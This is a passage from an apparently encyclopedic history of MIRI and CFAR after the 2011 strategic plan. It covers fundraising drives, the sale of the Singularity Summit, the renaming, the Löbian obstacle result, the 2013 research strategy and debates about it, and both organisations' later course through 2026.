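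In the summer drive, a group of donors including Tallinn promised to match up to $150,000 in gifts. The institute had raised $70,000 when it posted a reminder on LessWrong in July. Muehlhauser (2012) told supporters in *August 2012 Newsletter* that it reached the full $150,000 on the evening of 29 July. Matching brought the total to $300,000, though some of this may have gone to CFAR, because donors could earmark their gifts and the matching funds for it. The winter drive had a target of $115,000 and an original deadline of 5 January 2013. MIRI reported that the drive ended on 20 January, having raised $230,000 with matching.

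Muehlhauser was still worried in July. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders, and that was almost a third of the summer target. He knew one or two people who could turn Yudkowsky's ideas into technical papers and wanted the job, but he could not afford to hire them. The reforms added to the difficulty because they took time and money and donors found them dull. Donors were eager to see Friendly AI research, and Muehlhauser wrote that he had been fighting for a shift toward it since he became director. He thought the reforms would fail unless fundraising improved within three to six months.

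### What became of the unfinished goals

Karnofsky had wanted clear metrics, and Muehlhauser ended the review with six dated next steps, three of them due before January 2013. The institute finished separating CFAR and sold the Summit, so its staff no longer had to run it. It missed the third deadline, for Yudkowsky's series of articles "Open Problems in Friendly AI".

The "Open Problems" series was supposed to complete goal 1.1 and help recruit mathematicians. Muehlhauser (2012) told newsletter readers that Yudkowsky was planning it after "a long hiatus from AI research", and in the review he promised the first articles for late August. In late September a LessWrong reader asked whether the series was still coming. By December Yudkowsky had published 12 posts of a preliminary series on the theory of knowledge, and the institute promised "Open Problems" for the coming months. The delay mattered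 because Muehlhauser wanted to hire people to write up the series in technical form, then use the results to show mathematicians and computer scientists that Friendly AI contained problems they could work on.

Yudkowsky's books on rationality did not appear in 2012 either. In July the institute had the author of a best-selling science book on retainer to try writing them that autumn. One LessWrong reader was pleased that this would take pressure off Yudkowsky, while another called the lack of progress the one part of the review that really disappointed them. By December the institute was planning edited e-books of his essays. The institute, by then renamed, published the collection in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

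The institute had proposed a summer programme for gifted students only as part of Level Two, its plan for a larger budget, and not as one of the 20 goals. A similar programme began in 2012 anyway, when CFAR ran the first SPARC, a camp for mathematically gifted high school students. The institute's staff helped Christiano and others to organise it. Most of the students admitted had placed in the top 50 of the USA Math Olympiad or done as well in a similar contest.

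SPARC was for nearly the same kind of students as the programme in the plan and lasted about as long, but it had a different purpose. The institute had wanted to teach decision theory and anthropics (reasoning about what one's existence as an observer is evidence for), let students attempt research, and perhaps find future members of its team. Christiano's *SPARC* (2017) describes a 12-day camp for 30 students, with 30 hours of classes on mathematics, computer science, decision-making and the wider world. Its main aim was to help students who were already very good at quantitative problems to think as rigorously about other subjects. Muehlhauser said before the first camp that it would have no classes on existential risk, though he thought some students might become interested in Friendly AI "by osmosis".

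## What happened after the plan?

Within 20 months of publishing the plan, the institute had sold its conference, changed its name and adopted a new strategy centred on mathematics. Muehlhauser presented these changes as the next stage of the same project, now that the institute had enough supporters to concentrate on research. Several of the decisions followed from the plan, but others reversed it. The later histories of MIRI and CFAR have fewer documented connections to the plan.

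### The sale of the Summit and the new name

In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that taught courses on new technologies, bought the Singularity Summit. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute agreed to help produce some later Summits and to change its name to reduce confusion between the two organisations. The institute did not announce the price. Most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the institute still needed donors to pay for its daily operations.

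Muehlhauser called this the biggest change in the institute's operations since the first Summit in 2006. He wrote that the institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that the community had grown large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. He still gave no threshold for the change. In July he had estimated that a Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, which by his account the institute did not yet have.

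The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. *Greetings from The Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2013) describes a party that April where about 50 people celebrated the institute's "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute.

### A first result in mathematics

MIRI already had one piece of mathematics to build on, from a workshop in November 2012 where four participants spent a week on a problem about AI systems that modify themselves. The institute had held the workshop mainly to learn how large a team for such work should be and whether the problem was tractable, and had thought there was only a small chance of a significant result.

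An AI that acts only on what it can prove would have trouble trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules. It would have to prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about its own rules, so the AI could fully trust only successors with weaker rules. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

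The four participants found a possible way around it by using probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. But a system that assigns each sentence a probability, instead of calling it true or false, can describe its own probabilities with an error as small as one likes. Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano arrived with the idea and the group spent the week proving that version after version would fail, until one seemed to work. MIRI wrote only that the result might lead to a solution to the Löbian obstacle.

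MIRI published a draft on 22 March 2013. Within hours, several professional mathematicians had commented on it, including Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath Project. Muehlhauser took this as a sign that mathematics attracts academic attention much faster than philosophy or forecasting. MIRI used the comments as part of its case for its new strategy, though a few comments on a draft are weak evidence of lasting interest.

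### Why mathematics came first

MIRI (2013) published the strategy in April, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. It wrote that the short-term goals of the 2011 plan "were largely accomplished", but did not go through them one by one. The claim is fair for the plan's near-term priorities but generous for its full list of goals, especially the research goals.

The strategy distinguishes three kinds of research. Expository research explains ideas that experts have worked out but discussed only in conversation or scattered writings. Strategic research studies how AI will develop and which actions would reduce its risks. Friendly AI research is the technical work. Some of its problems, such as the Löbian obstacle, are mathematical because people can already state them precisely. Others are still philosophical, such as how to work out what people would value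 if they knew more and thought more clearly. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones eventually, much as Claude Shannon had done for the concept of information.

MIRI then considered where its money would do the most good. Its expository papers had been very useful, mainly as something to send to people newly interested in its work. But it already had a good number of them, and two larger works were on the way: a survey of proposals for handling AI risk, and a book by Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. MIRI valued good strategic research highly, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. However, few people could do it well, and newcomers struggled to catch up because the experts had not written down most of their analysis. It was similarly hard to get more philosophical work on Friendly AI by spending money.

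Mathematics had two advantages. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, so MIRI had something to offer that others did not. Mathematicians can also understand a clearly stated problem quickly and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Strategic research, by contrast, rests on several assumptions that many academics reject.

Experience soon weakened the second argument. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported that introducing new researchers to the problems had led to less independent work than he had hoped. He also found that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something very close to MIRI's interests without producing anything of value to it. The researchers who made the most progress thought explicitly about Friendly AI, and MIRI could not find such people just by posing attractive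 puzzles.

MIRI cut its outreach because it was unsure that more publicity would achieve much, and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, had begun to speak publicly about the same risks. Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI donor, co-founded the Cambridge group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Small workshops before new staff

MIRI did not immediately hire a team of mathematicians, partly because of the cost but more because it did not yet know how to produce this kind of research efficiently. A workshop for four to eight people would cost about $5,000. For the $80,000 that Yudkowsky had earned in 2011, MIRI could have held 16 workshops, varying the participants and the format each time.

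MIRI held five workshops in 2013, which 35 researchers attended. The first lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five stayed throughout. The other four lasted a week each, and the last of them, in December, led to seven technical reports. MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend future workshops. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

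The workshops were less successful at attracting established academics. Fifteen of the 35 participants had a doctorate, but only three were assistant professors or above, and nearly all were under 30. Perhaps the most common complaint Muehlhauser heard from leading researchers was that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend.

Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years combined. He counted only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers from the first 12 years, so the comparison is with a small body of work. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013, but had left much of it unpublished.

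MIRI expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that administrators are easier to find than researchers and free researchers from fundraising and paperwork. One workshop participant was Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who had taught himself the necessary mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks. He joined MIRI as a researcher and succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015.

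### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who had given Muehlhauser feedback during the planning, thought MIRI was promoting the wrong subject. He objected on LessWrong that MIRI was making a big push to popularise Friendly AI mathematics and almost no effort to interest people in strategy. He thought too few talented people were working on strategy and saw no obvious harm in recruiting more. But he thought promoting the mathematics might do harm, because people who came for an interesting problem could move on to making AI more powerful, and MIRI could not stop them if it later decided that the work was dangerous.

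Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. MIRI had paid Shulman for years to do mostly strategic work, most of its publications were about strategy, and Muehlhauser himself wrote analyses and interviewed experts. He also expected the mathematics to provide strategic information, such as how hard Friendly AI is and whether other organisations could do parts of the work. He admitted that it had provided very little so far.

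Muehlhauser and Wei Dai disagreed most about the knowledge that Yudkowsky and Shulman had never written down. Muehlhauser said he had tried many ways to get it written down, and that paying the two men more would not have helped. Wei Dai thought it was crazy to leave such ideas in two people's heads, where outsiders could not check them. He argued that newcomers only needed to catch up with what was already public, and that MIRI discouraged them by suggesting otherwise. Muehlhauser agreed that the situation was bad and tried posting quick, unpolished thoughts on LessWrong to start a discussion, but soon judged the experiment a failure.

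Muehlhauser was right about the volume of work. In its review of 2013, MIRI counted eight strategic or expository papers, four book chapters, 23 analysis posts and 16 expert interviews, although its authors had written the chapters in earlier years. Wei Dai had the better argument about recruitment, because all five workshops were about mathematics and decision theory. Muehlhauser also came closer to Dai's view. In the same review, he concluded that explaining completed strategic research was usually worth more per hour than doing new research, and he planned to publish short project descriptions for students who wanted to contribute.

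The worry about harm remained in June 2015, when a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised it. Soares accepted that MIRI's research might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He thought the research was still worth the risk, because he expected a disaster by default and saw few other routes to a good outcome. This argument depends on his pessimism, since someone who expected a good outcome without MIRI's research would have little reason to accept the risk.

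### What the 2013 strategy kept and what it reversed

Some decisions in 2013 directly continued the 2011 plan, in which the institute had intended to hand over rationality training, clarify its open problems and return Yudkowsky to research. In 2013 MIRI published descriptions of four open problems, in place of the series that Yudkowsky had failed to deliver. The one on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researchers' time, so for the next problem MIRI tried having Yudkowsky give a rough explanation in a Facebook group and having Rob Bensinger and others turn it into clear articles. The research workshops had also been in the plan, as one possible use of a larger budget.

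The sale of the Summit reversed the plan, although Muehlhauser had mentioned to LessWrong readers in 2011 that it might be sold. MIRI also reduced public outreach, which had been one of the four priorities for 2011–2012, and gave strategic research less than half of its research budget. The plan's larger budget would have paid for two more full-time researchers, but MIRI now wanted evidence from workshops before hiring anyone.

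The cut in outreach was somewhat at odds with what Muehlhauser heard from supporters in 2013. When he asked people who had recently become useful to MIRI, such as donors and workshop participants, how they had found it, they most often named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. This supports the theory behind the plan, that the rationality community would supply both money and researchers.

### A new director and a converted critic

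Muehlhauser left MIRI on 1 June 2015 for a research post at GiveWell. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he explained that he wanted to do research, which he had been reluctant to give up in 2011. Soares wrote on MIRI's blog that the organisation had "improved greatly under Luke's guidance".

Within two weeks of becoming director, Soares said that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and referred readers to Karnofsky's 2012 critique. Muehlhauser had tried to teach him, among other lessons, to attack the biggest constraint first instead of doing everything that seems important enough. A plan with 20 goals comes close to the second approach. Soares also listed the measures by which MIRI judged itself, including journal papers, workshop attendance and technical results by outsiders. Karnofsky had found measures of this kind missing.

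In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from being a sceptic to an advocate of supporting work on the risks of AI. He was by then helping to direct the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, and his change of view was a major reason for its work in the area.

The plan had little to do with Karnofsky's change of mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that he used to assume AI experts had strong arguments against the institute but didn't bother to state them. He expected them to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but it attracted a great deal of praise, and he found the criticisms unconvincing. He saw no AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015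 further persuaded him that the unstated arguments did not exist. Progress in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

Karnofsky gave MIRI's better operations and clearer focus only as a lesser reason for changing his mind. Even so, his account documents a link to the reforms of 2011 and 2012, some of which came from the plan. MIRI may have influenced him more through Bostrom's book, since its staff spent more than 100 hours giving feedback on drafts in 2013. He thought the book's message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, but stated more clearly and carefully. If so, a good explanation of existing arguments did more to persuade Karnofsky, MIRI's best-known critic, than the mathematics MIRI had chosen to prioritize.

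Karnofsky also softened his position on measurement. He still preferred projects with quick feedback, but after studying the history of philanthropy he saw more hope for long-term work that relies mainly on reasoning. He did not withdraw his criticism of how the institute had been run.

### CFAR from 2012 to 2026

CFAR remained closer to MIRI than the plan's case for separating them would suggest. It ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, for about 1,900 guests. At the end of 2025, its co-founder Anna Salamon wrote on behalf of CFAR that most donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or might reduce the risk in other ways. Some guests went on to work at MIRI, so CFAR carried on much of the recruitment that the plan had expected from the rationality community.

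Salamon came to regret that she had judged guests largely by whether they might work on AI safety, donate or help to spread the community's ideas, and that many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week. CFAR then spent about five years in what it called hibernation, although it offered some free experimental workshops in Prague. It returned with two pilot workshops, in California in November 2025 and in Texas in January 2026.

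The new CFAR no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety, and its instructors all work part-time. It charges most guests between $2,000 and $5,000. Salamon admitted that it had no proven way to support itself without its former donors, though it could sell its venue to cover a few years of costs. She also wrote that randomised trials have not verified most of CFAR's material.

Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, advised people not to attend. In the comments on CFAR's announcement, he wrote that he did not trust some of the team to care properly for participants in a vulnerable state, though he added that more than 95 per cent of past participants had not seemed to have such problems. He gave few specifics, so outsiders cannot easily assess the warning. Salamon acknowledged that some former colleagues opposed the restart and said the November workshop had avoided the faults she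 saw in the old ones. CFAR (2026) later announced another workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, for 30 September to 4 October.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI focused mainly on mathematics for several years, then began a more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. Malo Bourgon, who had been MIRI's programme manager in 2013, took over the senior leadership role in 2023, and Soares became MIRI's president. Bourgon then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

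His two main reasons were that MIRI no longer expected researchers to learn how to control AI smarter than humans before someone built it, and that politicians and the public had responded to warnings in 2023 better than MIRI had expected. Neither reason comes from the 2011 plan. Like the plan, the new approach gives outreach a large role. But in 2011 the institute mainly wanted supporters who would fund research or do it, and MIRI now wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

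In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. Besides extinction, the service covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for these will take more interest in extinction.

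Soares has become one of MIRI's main public voices and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported in October that Soares had stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. That autumn MIRI was also responding to calls from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown in the industry.
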